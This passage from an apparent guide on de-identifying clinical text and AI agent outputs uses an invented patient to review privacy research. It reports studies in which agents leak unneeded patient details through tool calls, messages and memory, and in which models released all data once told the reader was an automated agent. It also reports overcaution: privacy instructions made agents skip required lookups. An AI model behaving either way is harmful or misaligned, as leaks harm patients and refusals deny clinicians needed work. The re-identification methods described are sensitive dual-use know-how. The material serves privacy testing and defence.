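Running the same attack on the original records, and comparing both results with random guessing, helps show how much protection the rewording provides. If the attack traces 20% of the summaries, this suggests that rewording gave little protection if it also traces 25% of the originals, but much more if it traces 95% of them. The tester should also read the summaries that were easiest to trace, because an average risk of 1% could mean that a hundred patients each face a 1% risk, or that 99 are safe and one, probably Maria, could be found by anybody.

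The result will apply only to the attack that the hospital tried. Huang and colleagues designed their method to list candidates with a 95% chance of including the right person. On a collection of blog posts, the list included the right author 94% of the time when the attacker had ten other posts by each author. With only one other post by each author and no recalibration, the figure fell to 83.5%. A hospital that tested its summaries against last year's chatbot, or against a recipient who has since bought a claims database, would need to run the test again.

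## Accounting for agents that gather details over many steps

An AI agent working on a case usually writes many texts, including a new summary at each visit. Each text can pass a privacy check on its own even though someone who reads them all could identify the patient.

### How separate messages add up

Suppose Maria Lopez's hospital has 200,000 patients, and an agent sends four messages about her under the same random case number. The counts in this table are invented:

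| Recipient | Detail in the message | Patients who fit this message | Patients who fit every message so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug database | woman in her forties | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Poisons agent | rattlesnake bite | 40 | 3 |
| Scheduling tool | drives a school bus | 150 | 1 |
| Kidney agent | Fabry disease | 12 | 1 |

Each message fits more than ten patients, so checking the messages one at a time would find nothing wrong, even with the threshold that the Medicare and Medicaid agency uses for published counts. Only Maria fits the first three messages combined. The fourth does the most harm, even though it doesn't lower the count, because anyone who has the first three now learns that she has Fabry disease.

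As long as the details are accurate, another message can reduce the number of patients who fit the description but can't increase it. The hospital also can't take a message back, so if the agent later describes Maria more vaguely, the recipients still have the earlier details.

The risk depends on who can put the messages together. Four companies that never share data each see one row of the table. The common case number would make the rows easy to combine if they did share data, so the agent should use a different number for each recipient. Different numbers wouldn't help if one company runs the language model behind all four services.

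Details can accumulate across finished summaries in the same way. If the hospital releases one summary of Maria's stay for a snakebite study and another for a Fabry study, a reader who matches them by age, job and year has both sets of details.

### How quickly a conversation narrows to a few patients

Weatherhead and colleagues simulated this with 133,262 synthetic patients. They picked 5,000 at random and disclosed up to 11 details about each, one at a time: age by decade, sex, race, ethnicity, marital status, two diagnoses, the main medication, whether the patient had had a procedure, whether they had an allergy, and the year of their first visit. None of these is on the Safe Harbor list. After each step, they counted how many of the 133,262 patients matched everything disclosed so far. This count is k for that patient.

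The age decade alone cut the median k to about 13,700. By the end, k was below 11 for 86.2% of the patients and below 5 for 79.9%, and 64.6% were unique. The order of the details affected how soon this happened:

| Order of details | Median steps to reach k < 5 | Range for the middle half of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics first, as doctors often present a case | 7 | 7 to 8 |
| Random | 8 | 6 to 9 |
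| Rarest first | 4 | 3 to 5 |

The order in which an agent shares facts doesn't change the final count, so saving the rare facts for last helps only if the conversation ends before the agent shares them. Maria's agent would probably mention the rattlesnake in its first question to a poison specialist.

A patient who is unique among 133,262 records isn't necessarily unique in the population. If the same combination of details were equally common in a state of seven million people, about 53 of them would share it. However, someone who knows which hospital treated the patient might need to search far fewer records. The 64.6% figure therefore depends on the number of records searched as well as on the details.

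Even when fewer than five people match the details in a conversation (k < 5), an attacker who wants to identify the patient would still need the conversation, a list of named people with the same details, and some way to choose between the remaining candidates. Weatherhead and colleagues know of no published case in which someone re-identified a patient from a clinical conversation with a language model. They attribute this to how new such conversations are, though few people may have tried.

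Synthetic patients also differ from real ones because the generator creates many attributes independently, while real illnesses and treatments cluster. A common pair such as diabetes and metformin would leave more candidates than the simulation suggests, and a rare pair would leave fewer. The dataset also records ancestry in fine detail, which may explain why ethnicity produced one of the two largest drops. However, the simulation understates the risk by leaving out laboratory results and free text, since a doctor who pastes in a whole note discloses far more than one detail at a time. The researchers can't say whether the simulation overstates or understates the risk overall, so the steady fall over a handful of steps is a more reliable finding than the 79.9% figure.

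It isn't settled whether a series of such messages meets Safe Harbor. On a strict reading, each message passes if it contains none of the 18 identifiers. But the actual knowledge condition also covers combinations, and a doctor who sends seven messages knows what the first six contained. Weatherhead and colleagues found no HHS guidance or enforcement action on this question. A hospital relying on Safe Harbor should judge the whole series, since the recipient has all the messages.

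### Repeat visits and follow-up questions

A patient who comes back gives the agent more to disclose. *PrivMeSA* measured this with real emergency department records of patients who had between three and ten visits. An agent inside the hospital consulted more capable models outside it, and the researchers counted the patients whom the outgoing messages narrowed to ten or fewer candidates:

| Method | One visit | All the patient's visits together |
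|---|---|---|
| Agent with privacy instructions | 48% | 92% |
| Software rewrites each message before it leaves | 1% | 8% |
| The same rewriting with a weaker local model | 42% | 91% |
| Agent trained on a privacy score for the whole exchange | 0% | 0% |

The attacker again had the hospital's own patient list, which made matching unusually easy, but the comparison between the two columns is still useful. Rewriting each message looked almost perfect when the researchers examined one visit at a time, but it left 8% of patients exposed once they linked the visits.

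The training in the last row rewarded the agent for correct answers and for keeping everything it had sent, taken together, consistent with many patients. This training didn't make the agent less accurate. The trained agent got 59% of its clinical predictions right, compared with 56% for the agent that had only instructions.

Some of the outside models asked follow-up questions about the patient's job or household. When the researchers trained an agent without such questions and then tested it with them, it disclosed a personal detail in 81% of cases. A hospital that tests an agent only with questions about the medical problem could miss this weakness.

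*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) also found that follow-ups increase disclosure. Agents disclosed protected information 25.9% of the time when asked to confirm a detail, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% for other kinds of turn. But the study found no sustained build-up over long conversations, since about 62% of first-time disclosures happened between the first and third turns. This conflicts with the simulation less than it seems to, because the study counted secrets, while Weatherhead and colleagues counted matching patients. An ordinary detail such as marital status can halve the number of matches without being secret. The early disclosures suggest that a hospital should start counting with the first message.

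### Agents that can search the web

An agent that reads a summary may combine it with details from other sources. *AgentDoxx* tested this with 822 synthetic interviews about using AI at work. A language model wrote them from facts about real people who had named themselves on Reddit and linked to public pages. The researchers removed direct identifiers and told 15 model configurations, 11 of which could search the web, to identify the speakers.

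The five best configurations were right 47.0% to 48.3% of the time. Three models with no web access identified 15% to 28% of the speakers from what they had learned in training. The models' confidence ratings were also fairly reliable. The six strongest search-enabled configurations were correct on 89% to 97% of the answers they marked as high-confidence.

The researchers then tried several defences on a sample of 143 interviews, all of which at least one configuration had already identified:

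| Version | Average accuracy of 12 configurations |
|---|---|
| Original interview | 75.1% |
| Names and similar details masked | 62.0% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 45.9% |
| Original, with an instruction not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

After masking, at least one configuration still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the sample. The instruction reduced average accuracy the most, but its effect varied widely. Two configurations stopped naming people altogether, while Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 47.6%.

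Of the answers that withheld the person's name, 37% came after the model had already retrieved it, and 58% still described the person's distinguishing details. In one case, the model returned an empty answer after sending two search queries that contained the person's real name. If a hospital's agent did this with a patient, the search company would have the patient's name even though the hospital's staff saw nothing wrong.

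These percentages don't apply to patients. Everyone in the test had chosen to publish a lot about themselves, and interviews about work are full of career details. Most patients have no web page about their illness. Even for interviews, the rate can be much lower. The same researchers examined 1,250 real anonymised interviews, with no confirmed list of identities to check matches against, and found 43 matches (3.4%) that they could verify.

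Name masking probably fails here too, because a job and an unusual event remain in the text after the name is removed. A newspaper story about the bite would help identify Maria in the same way that a web page helps identify a professional. Wrong answers can also cause harm. When the right name was in the search results but the model answered incorrectly, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time. A stranger could then believe that another bus driver has Fabry disease.

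### What agents send to tools and to each other

An agent makes most of its disclosures before it writes the final answer. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 1,000 invented scenarios, a quarter of them in healthcare. In one workflow the paper describes, a scheduling agent sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent, then returned a harmless appointment confirmation.

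In 62.4% of the healthcare runs, sensitive details that the task didn't need appeared in a message or the shared memory but not in the final answer, compared with 41.7% of runs across all subjects. Filtering the final answer cut the leak rate there from 48% to 1% in the runs without an attacker, but the rate inside the system stayed at 31%.

The researchers counted unnecessary details as leaks even when both agents belonged to the same organisation, although a hospital could lawfully share many of those details for treatment. They also tested old models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Leak rates varied widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked details in internal messages in 28% of runs, and Mistral Large did so in 96%.

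Agents may be less careful when told another machine will read the text. In an example from *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026), a model refused to release any of nine details about an invented patient. The researchers then changed one sentence of its instructions to describe the recipient as an automated agent, and the model released all nine.

Calls to outside software have a similar problem. *ToolMinimize* (2026) found an average of about 3.7 unnecessary sensitive items per call, with medical details appearing even in travel and financial requests. In the tests for *ArguShield* (2026), agents completed 96% of their tasks but often included optional insurance details or medical notes, which a hospital would miss if it measured only task completion.

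### Memory shared between patients

Agents that keep notes from one case to the next can also put one patient's details into another's summary. Suppose the agent saved a note on how Fabry disease affected Maria's treatment. A month later, a doctor asks it about another snakebite, and it retrieves that note because the cases are similar. The new patient's summary might then mention "a previous bus driver with Fabry disease" or, worse, wrongly say that the new patient has the disease.

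*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such mistakes become more common as an assistant's memory grows. The assistant handled roughly 4,000 messages about refills, tests and appointments for a fictional medical practice. After every 200 messages, the researchers froze its memory and asked it the same 40 questions, once with the memory and once without.

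Memory generally caused more violations as it grew, even though nobody was attacking the system. In this test and a similar university test, violation rates reached about 30% to 50% for designs that searched widely through old cases. A design that kept only recent messages often stayed between 10% and 20%. Designs that retrieved summaries instead of the original messages tended to have more violations, because a summary can merge facts from separate cases.

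These rates are much higher than a real practice should expect, because the researchers chose questions that had caused trouble in a trial run and counted other failures, such as promises the assistant had no authority to make. An automated judge flagged the violations, and a human reviewer agreed with only 62% of the memory-related ones in the medical test. The upward trend is more convincing, since there is no obvious reason for the judge's errors to increase as memory grows.

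Some leaks happen simply because a search for one user's notes returns another's. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes research that traced leaks between users to this problem in a shared store. Tests that find few or no leaks can be misleading. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) looks at private facts that emerge when an agent joins records from separate sessions, and suggests that some agents disclosed less partly because their searches missed relevant records. Those records were still in the store, and a different question might retrieve them.

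### Text that a model memorised in training

A model can also reveal a patient's details without retrieving anything, if it memorised them in training. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained a language model on 378,035 identifiable notes from 192 family practices. They then gave it different amounts of information about a patient and asked it to write a note.

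Given only public facts such as age, job and marital status, the model did little better than chance at revealing sensitive diagnoses. When the researchers supplied the kind of details found on an appointment reminder, 95.9% of the generated notes copied some text from the patient's real ones, drawing on an average of 2.8 different notes. The AUC was 91 out of 100 for abortion and 82 for HIV. Scores were much lower for patients whose notes weren't in the training data, so the model wasn't simply guessing from age and sex.

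The AUC figures cover only the generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis, which was about a third of them for abortion and HIV. Also, 36% of the copied text was harmless standard template wording, such as a list of normal findings.

This was close to a worst case, because the researchers left the names in the training notes and chose patients who all had at least one sensitive diagnosis, so it doesn't show that a model trained on de-identified notes would leak as much. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) provides tests meant to separate harmful memorisation from ordinary medical inference in models trained on de-identified tables of records.

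A hospital that tunes a summariser on its own charts should run a test like this before anyone uses the model. The test should include relatives and billing staff as possible attackers, since they often see appointment reminders. Removing duplicate passages from the training notes may also help, because doctors often copy text from one visit to the next and models are more likely to memorise repeated text.

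### Keeping a tally for each patient

To catch details that could identify a patient in combination, the hospital needs a record of what it has already disclosed about each patient, to whom and when. Before the agent sends a message, software would add the new details to that record and count the patients who match all of them. It should do this once for the details this recipient has received and once for the details all recipients have received. If either count falls below a set threshold, the agent has to remove or generalise a detail, or ask a person.

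For Maria, a threshold of 11 would stop the second message, because only three women in their forties had a rattlesnake bite. The poisons specialist can't help without knowing about the bite, and the drug database already has her sex and age. If treatment requires the details, it is better to send them as PHI to a provider or contractor that may lawfully receive them. The tally matters most when the hospital relies on the text being de-identified.

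Simpler tallies give each type of detail a score. *PlanTwin* (2026) adds up a cost for each field it releases and blocks any release that would exceed the budget. Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, also allows for combinations:

score = sum of w × (1 + α × d)

Here w is the weight of each type of detail disclosed so far, d is the number of other types disclosed with it, and α sets how much combinations count. A medical condition has a weight of 0.85 and a location 0.5. Once the score reaches a threshold, the software replaces the real details in the conversation with false ones.

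This works badly for Maria. The system has no category for occupation or age in decades, and it counts the snakebite and Fabry disease only once between them because both are medical conditions. The four messages in the table would score 0.85, well below 1.5, the lowest threshold in the tests. A common cold would score the same. Replacing the details later doesn't remove them from messages the outside company has already received. Panjwani tested the system on only four invented conversations.

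Counting real patients avoids the first problem, because Fabry disease matches far fewer people than a cold does. *PlanTwin* mentions this as a stronger option, and *PrivMeSA* used such counts in training. But Weatherhead and colleagues warn that nobody has established how live counting would affect doctors' work, and too many alerts could lead them to ignore it. A hospital's database may also lack fields for a patient's job or for what happened to her. If the software skips those details, its count will be too high, so the patient will look safer than she is.

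### Limiting what an agent can retrieve

The most direct way to limit what an agent can disclose is to give each patient a separate memory and let the agent open only the one for the current case, since it can't disclose details it never received. General lessons can go into a shared store if someone has checked that they don't describe a particular patient.

The hospital can also restrict tools by task. Lee and colleagues ran 374,000 trials in which agents could call a tool that returned names, addresses and other identifiers. Excluding trials that told the agent to gather everything it could, three of the five models called the tool in 10.5% to 24.4% of the trials that didn't need it, while Claude Opus 4.8 never did. These unneeded calls were most common when the user claimed, without proof, that someone had approved them. The calls didn't clearly improve the answers.

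A second check before each call nearly eliminated the problem. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed 1,356 unnecessary calls proposed by another model and blocked all of them, but it also blocked 0.6% of the necessary calls. The researchers had given it the same rule they used to decide which calls were necessary, so it would probably do worse in a hospital where the purpose is less clear. When the task is known in advance, a fixed rule is simpler. For example, a rule could stop an agent that checks drug interactions from retrieving the patient's address, which it doesn't need.

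Privacy instructions alone can keep agents from doing necessary work. A general instruction to avoid identifiers led Claude Opus 4.8 to skip 15.4% of the lookups that its tasks required. In the *ArguShield* tests, instructions also made agents fail more tasks. A check on each release cut unauthorised disclosures on standard tasks from 84% to 9% and kept task success at 97%. That success rate assumes that users approve every request for permission.

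Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested a monitor for shared memory that checks the retrieved notes before the agent writes anything. It caught 97% of the violations in the medical practice. Judging by its average scores, a little under half of its alarms were false, so having the monitor remove the suspect note automatically would be better than interrupting a doctor each time.

### Auditing the steps before the answer

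Under the strictest policy that Lee and colleagues tested, 48% to 93% of the unnecessary calls left no identifier in the answer, so checking answers for identifiers would miss them. The hospital should therefore log each tool call, search query, message between agents and change to memory, along with the patient and the purpose.

A hospital can test the system beforehand with invented patients whose names and numbers appear nowhere else. If one of those names turns up in a search query or in another patient's notes, the hospital can use the log to trace where it came from. But El Yagoubi and colleagues found that searching for exact words caught only 8% of leaks, because agents had reworded most of the details. Adding a language model that compared meanings raised the share caught to 93%.

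The logs will also contain PHI, often more than any single summary. The hospital should restrict access to the logs and delete them on a schedule, but keep the tally for as long as recipients may still have the messages.

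## Choosing a rewriting method that lowers the risk

Restricting what an agent can retrieve keeps unneeded details out of a summary, but a summary for a snakebite study still has to mention the snakebite. The hospital can delete or blur the details that remain, which leaves the text true but vaguer. It can also replace them with false ones, which may hide Maria Lopez better but makes the text unsafe to use in treating her.

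### Masking and the medical facts it removes

Besides missing some identifiers, masking tools delete words that aren't identifiers, including some that matter medically. If a tool deletes "stop" from "stop smoking", it reverses the advice.

Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues measured this in *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), using 204 letters referring patients to joint specialists and 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC. They sampled 500 wrong redactions by each tool, and a computer scientist and a physician judged which changed something clinically relevant. Physicians rated a change as severe if it could affect diagnosis or treatment.

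| Text | Tool | Clinically relevant, out of 500 | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral letters | Llama 3.3 | 89 | 67 |
| | Deidentify, adapted to the letters | 22 | 15 |
| | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 14 | 10 |
| Discharge summaries | Deidentify | 444 | 387 |
| | ClinicalBERT | 263 | 218 |
| | Llama 3.3 | 252 | 195 |

Llama 3.3 made only 2,404 wrong redactions in total, against 29,609 for ClinicalBERT with Presidio, although it looks like the worst choice for the letters. Extrapolating from the samples gives roughly 430 clinically relevant deletions for Llama and 830 for ClinicalBERT with Presidio. A hospital comparing tools needs both the total number of wrong redactions and the number that are clinically relevant.

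The researchers also used a language model to compare short chunks of the letters before and after redaction. By this measure, 90% to 95% of the text kept its clinical meaning. The real figure is probably lower, because the same check missed 29% to 46% of the changes that people had found in a sample of letters.

### Realistic substitutes for names and dates

Replacing real names with believable false ones is called "hiding in plain sight", after the title of a 2013 study by David Carrell and colleagues that Palacios and colleagues cite. This makes a real name that was left in by mistake harder to spot, but it can also make the record contradict itself.

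*Consistent Relexicalization of Clinical Documents using Graph-Based Approach* (Das, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which software changes a patient's birth year from 1973 to 1980. The note, from 2023, still dates the start of the knee pain to around the patient's 50th birthday, although the new birth year would make the patient 43. The software also turns one doctor into two people, because he appears as "Jon Smith" in one place and "J Smith" in another. A researcher counting the patient's doctors would get the wrong number.

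Their own system links every mention of a person across a patient's documents, gives each person one false name, and moves all the patient's dates by the same number of days. In tests on 400 documents, it replaced 92.5% of names and other personal details consistently, compared with 62.1% for a method that relied on prompts and fixed rules. For relationships between dates and ages, the figures were 91.9% and 46.0%. The system did worst on the order of events, at 81.8%, so a study of whether a drug came before a symptom would still need the original dates.

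The system also rejects dates that make no medical sense, such as one that puts a seasonal illness in the wrong season. This makes the false dates more realistic but reveals a little about the real ones. Rattlesnakes are much less active in winter, so a believable false date for Maria's bite would probably fall in the warmer months, as the real one did.

### Generalising details and asking a model to rewrite

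Generalising replaces a detail with a broader category, such as "transport worker" for "school bus driver" or "inherited disorder" for "Fabry disease". The text stays true, but a kidney researcher can do very little with "inherited disorder", and several broad details together may still fit only one person.

A hospital can leave these choices to a language model by asking it to rewrite the note, and the prompt can be very simple. Liu and Nguyen (2024), in *Rephrasing Electronic Health Records for Pretraining Clinical Language Models*, asked four small models for a paraphrase in "high quality professional medical English language". They gave the models about 300 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, because earlier work had found that models tended to lose information when they rephrased longer passages.

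They wanted to produce training text, and adding it to real notes improved the language models they trained. But they didn't mention privacy in their prompts or measure whether rewriting had changed the clinical meaning.

### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

A model can anonymise text better with feedback on which details could still identify the patient. Iterative anonymisation, introduced in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), provides this feedback by having an attacker model predict personal attributes after each edit. It beat paraphrasing in the exam-question tests by Xin and colleagues. However, the attacker model predicts only the attributes on a list, which in a standard version are age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. A rattlesnake bite isn't on this list, so the rewriting might leave it in.

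*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes a system called AURA that addresses this. A model with web search first looks for anything else that could identify the person and adds it to the list. AURA then masks the risky phrases, generates several sets of replacements, and chooses the version that reveals least. If two versions are equally private, it picks the one that keeps more useful content.

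The researchers tested the rewriting method on 53 real interviews about using AI at work, all of which a search agent had already traced to a person or small group. Three attacker models with web search then tried to identify the speakers from the rewritten text. To measure how useful the text remained, the researchers paired facts about each speaker's background with findings from the interview and counted how many pairs a model could still recover.

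| Method | Identified, out of 53 | Useful pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking with Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed prompt | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short prompt | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting, eight attributes | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with the longer list | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

The detailed prompt gave much less protection than the short one. It specified what to keep as well as what to change, and the model probably kept too much. Hospitals that write long prompts to keep the medical content intact should test for this.

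The texts were interviews, not medical records, and the researchers chose them because they were easy to trace, so the ranking is more useful to a hospital than the percentages.

A hospital also couldn't copy AURA's first step, because searching the web for details of Maria's case could disclose her PHI to the search company. A nurse who knows the case could draw up the longer list instead. The rest can run inside the hospital. Li and colleagues got similar results with models that anyone can download. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) and *GRASP* (2026) both train one small model to attack, edit and judge the text. But a model checking its own work may miss the same clue twice.

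### Editing the facts before writing the text

*Anonpsy*, by two psychiatric researchers at Yonsei University in South Korea, takes a different approach for psychiatric histories, in which the patient's life story can be as identifying as a name. It has three stages:

1. A language model converts the history into a graph, a network of linked facts. The links record which symptoms belong to which diagnosis and what each treatment was for. Times become days before or after the hospital visit.
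2. Software and the model change identifying details but keep the links and the timing. They alter age, sex, ethnicity and job within limits set by the diagnosis, and swap test results for others in the same clinical range. They also divide each symptom episode into a situation, a thought, an emotion and a behaviour, so that the same symptom can appear in a new scene.
3. The model writes a new history from the edited graph.

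A rewrite might change a patient who believes that television newsreaders are criticising him into one who hears criticism in station announcements. This keeps the symptom the same but makes a relative less likely to recognise the story.

The researchers ran the system on 90 published teaching cases from the American Psychiatric Association. For comparison, they had the same language model rewrite each case directly. They prompted it to change the life story and keep the diagnosis, then prompted it again to check the draft for copied details.

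Five psychiatrists then each compared both versions of ten cases with the originals. They rated the risk of re-identification from 1 (none) to 5 (very high), where 3 meant that a knowledgeable insider might suspect it was the same patient. The mean was 1.54 for *Anonpsy* and 2.80 for direct rewriting, and no *Anonpsy* version scored above 3. In 41 of the 50 comparisons, the psychiatrists found the direct rewrite more similar to the original. When GPT-5 rated all 90 cases on the same scale, the gap was much smaller, 1.66 against 1.99.

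The psychiatrists based these ratings on their judgment and did not try to identify anyone. They had also just read the original, so they were more like a colleague who knew the case than a stranger searching online.

The evidence that the diagnosis survives is encouraging but thinner. The psychiatrists diagnosed another ten cases in all three versions, and GPT-5 diagnosed all 90. The first two rows show how well their answers matched the published diagnoses, with 1 as a perfect match:

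| Measure | Original | *Anonpsy* | Direct rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists' diagnoses | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5's diagnoses | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Psychiatrists who found the published diagnosis consistent with the text | 96% | 90% | 96% |

No pair of versions showed a statistically significant difference, but a test with ten cases could easily miss a modest loss. An overall test did find a difference among the three versions for GPT-5's diagnoses. The order of editing also seems to matter. The system normally rewrites the most recent episodes first. When the researchers reversed this order, the share of cases in which GPT-5 accepted the published diagnosis fell from 76.5% to 64.4%.

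The method works less well when the illness itself is distinctive. Two psychiatrists gave one rewritten case a 3 because the patient had Lyme disease, which they considered rare enough that colleagues could remember the case by it. In another case, severe obsessive-compulsive disorder brought the original patient to mind even though the details had changed. Maria's Fabry disease would cause the same problem.

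### Replacing words at random

Differentially private rewriting replaces words at random, with similar words more likely to be chosen. One technique, metric differential privacy, represents each word as a list of numbers, adds noise to the numbers, and picks the word closest to the result. Another, RANTEXT, draws the replacement from a list of random length containing similar words.

Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, tried both on 102 intensive care notes, with ε from 8 to 1,024. They then used the protected notes to train models for two tasks. One was to tell drugs from disorders, and the other was to decide whether a drug had caused a disorder or treated it. A score of 1 is perfect:

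| Training text | Drug or disorder | Caused or treated |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic de-identification | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Redacted by a language model | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Metric method, ε = 8 | 0.04 | too little text left |
| RANTEXT, ε = 8 | 0.19 | too little text left |
| RANTEXT, ε = 512 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Redacted, then RANTEXT, ε = 512 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Redacted, then RANTEXT, ε = 1,024 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

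The scores are erratic, and 0.19 appears at many settings, probably because the trained model gave the same answer every time. Even the best result for the second task was little more than half the original score.

RANTEXT used alone at high ε left more than 70% of the personal details in the text. Leakage stayed below 10% only when a language model redacted the text before noise was added, so Miranda and colleagues recommend masking first and adding noise second. That order is sensible if a hospital has to use noise, but their figures are also a good reason to leave noise out when the text must support medical research.

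Baroud and colleagues limit the loss of useful information by rewriting only the phrases that a detector flags as indirectly identifying. They simulated an attacker with background information on 50 patients. The attacker matched 99.6% of the notes to patients before rewriting and 26% afterwards, about the same as when the software rewrote every word. The notes remained about as useful for predicting patients' procedures, scoring 80.1 before and after, compared with 66.9 for full rewriting.

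But the detector found only 37% of the phrases describing unusual circumstances, the category that would probably include a rattlesnake bite. Selective rewriting can still change medical facts. In the paper's invented example, it turned 30 years of smoking into 50 months of alcohol.

### What ε protects when the unit is a word, a note or a patient

A value of ε means little until the hospital knows what it applies to. The factor e^ε limits how much one unit of the input can change the probability of an output, and the unit can be very small or quite large:

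- **A word.** Baroud and colleagues used ε = 25 or more per word for their main method, and e²⁵ is about 72 billion. The limits also add up. In their example the software changed 19 words, so the limit for all of them together is 19 × 25 = 475.
- **A note.** If Maria has ten notes and ε is 1 for each, removing all ten can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. For one note, the factor is 2.7.
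- **A patient.** Here the unit is everything in Maria's own record, so ε = 1 really does limit the factor to 2.7, however many notes she has. This is probably what she would expect the promise to mean, though it wouldn't cover what her daughter's record says about her.

The third kind of guarantee is the one to ask a vendor for. Even with that guarantee, a small ε doesn't mean the text contains no identifiers. In *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026) trained models on clinical notes with protection for each record, then used the models to write synthetic notes. At ε = 1, protected identifiers from the real notes reappeared in 27 of 1,304 synthetic notes. This may be because a name that occurs in many notes can influence the model even when each note has little effect.

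### Maria's record rewritten three ways

With realistic substitutes, Maria's line might become:

> Elena Ruiz, 47, school bus driver from Dalhart, Texas, admitted 14 April 2026 with a rattlesnake bite; has Fabry disease.

Repeated rewriting with a long list of attributes might produce:

> A middle-aged transport worker in Texas needed hospital treatment for a venomous bite in 2026 and has an inherited disorder.

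Editing the facts first, as *Anonpsy* does, might produce:

> A 51-year-old hotel cook came to hospital with a rattlesnake bite; she has Fabry disease.

| Detail | Substitutes | Repeated rewriting | Edited facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | false | removed | removed |
| Age | true | blurred | false |
| Job | true | blurred | false |
| Place | false town, true state | state only | removed |
| Date | false day and month | year only | removed |
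| Rattlesnake bite | true | blurred | true |
| Fabry disease | true | blurred | true |

Someone could still find Maria from the first version by searching the news for a school bus driver and a rattlesnake. The false town might stop a reader from finding her, or lead them to a real bus driver in Dalhart who has never been ill. The second version gives a stranger the least to search for and contains nothing false, but a snakebite researcher couldn't tell that a snake was involved. The third would mislead a neighbour looking for a bus driver, but not someone who knew about both the bite and the Fabry disease.

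The third version also depends on good medical rules. Changing the patient's sex would hide Maria's identity better, but Fabry disease is usually more severe in men, so the case could become misleading. The rules in *Anonpsy* cover psychiatric diagnoses, so a general hospital would have to write its own.

None of these versions suits Maria's care, because her kidney specialist needs her real age, dates and diagnosis. The third version is the best of the three for teaching, because students need a believable case rather than Maria's. Substitutes work for developers who need text that looks like a real chart, if the hospital also deals with the mentions of her job and the bite.

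For research, the hospital should first identify the facts the study will analyse and keep them unchanged. A study of snakebites at work could reach wrong results if the software had changed a patient's job from bus driver to cook. If the study needs most of the identifying facts, a limited data set or a secure research environment is a better choice than heavy rewriting. Otherwise, the hospital should rewrite the finished summary rather than the full note, because Hughes and colleagues found that anonymising after summarising leaked less.

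The hospital should label any text with altered facts and keep it out of the patient's chart and the agent's memory. If an agent later retrieved the third version while preparing Maria's case, it could misstate her age to her doctor.

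## Certifying generated text by expert determination

A rewritten summary may still be PHI. Safe Harbor won't work for a study that needs the month of each snakebite or the county where it happened, because the hospital would have to remove both. Expert Determination has no list of forbidden details, so an expert can leave in the month, the county or even the town if the risk of identification stays very small. The expert can also require the hospital to remove a detail that isn't on the Safe Harbor list, such as Maria Lopez's job.

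### What the expert has to decide

Under 45 CFR 164.514(b)(1), the expert must have the knowledge and experience to use "generally accepted" statistical and scientific methods for making information unidentifiable. The expert uses these methods to judge whether the risk that an anticipated recipient could identify an individual from the information is very small, and documents the analysis.

No particular degree or licence qualifies someone as an expert. HHS says its enforcement office would consider the person's training, professional experience and practice in de-identifying health information. A statistician who has worked only on tables might satisfy that office, but a hospital releasing summaries should look for someone who has also tested de-identified text.

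HHS gives no number for a "very small" risk because a dataset that is safe in one setting may be risky in another. The expert sets the level according to the anticipated recipient's ability to identify patients. If the hospital sends summaries to a software company, the expert should consider what the company's staff could do with the AI tools they have. If the hospital posts the summaries online, anyone could read them, so a determination written for the company doesn't justify posting the same text. The Privacy Rule no longer restricts the text once it is de-identified, so the hospital needs a contract to stop the company from passing it on.

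The expert can't accept a greater risk in exchange for more useful text. If every version that a researcher could use carries more than a very small risk, the expert can't certify any of them.

The hospital must show the documentation to HHS on request but doesn't have to publish it. The rule doesn't require an expiry date, though some experts set one after estimating how quickly computing power and outside data will change. According to HHS, text the hospital has already released doesn't stop counting as de-identified merely because the certificate expires, but an expert needs to review the risk again before later releases to the same recipient. This is less reassuring for summaries than for old billing tables, because a company that keeps Maria's summary can give it to newer models that may be better at identifying her.

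### Judging Maria's details by HHS's criteria

HHS suggests assessing each detail by its replicability, availability and distinguishability. Replicability is how consistently the detail recurs for the same person. Availability is whether an outside source links it to a name, and who can access that source. Distinguishability is how far the detail separates the person from everyone else. A birth date is highly replicable and available, and it is very distinguishing in combination with sex and ZIP code. A blood glucose result changes from test to test and rarely appears outside health care with a name attached.

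The price of public records also affects their availability. HHS notes that North Carolina's voter list was free while Wisconsin's cost more than $15,000, so an expert might consider the same medical data riskier to release in North Carolina.

For Maria's summary, an expert might reach these judgments:

| Detail | Replicability | Availability with her name | Distinguishability |
|---|---|---|---|
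| Woman aged 47 | high | high | low |
| School bus driver | fairly high | medium; perhaps a school website or social media | medium |
| Rattlesnake bite in March 2026 | happened once | high if a newspaper named her, otherwise low | high |
| Fabry disease | high; she has had it since birth | low unless she has written about it | high |
| Blood pressure on admission | low | low | low alone, higher with other readings |

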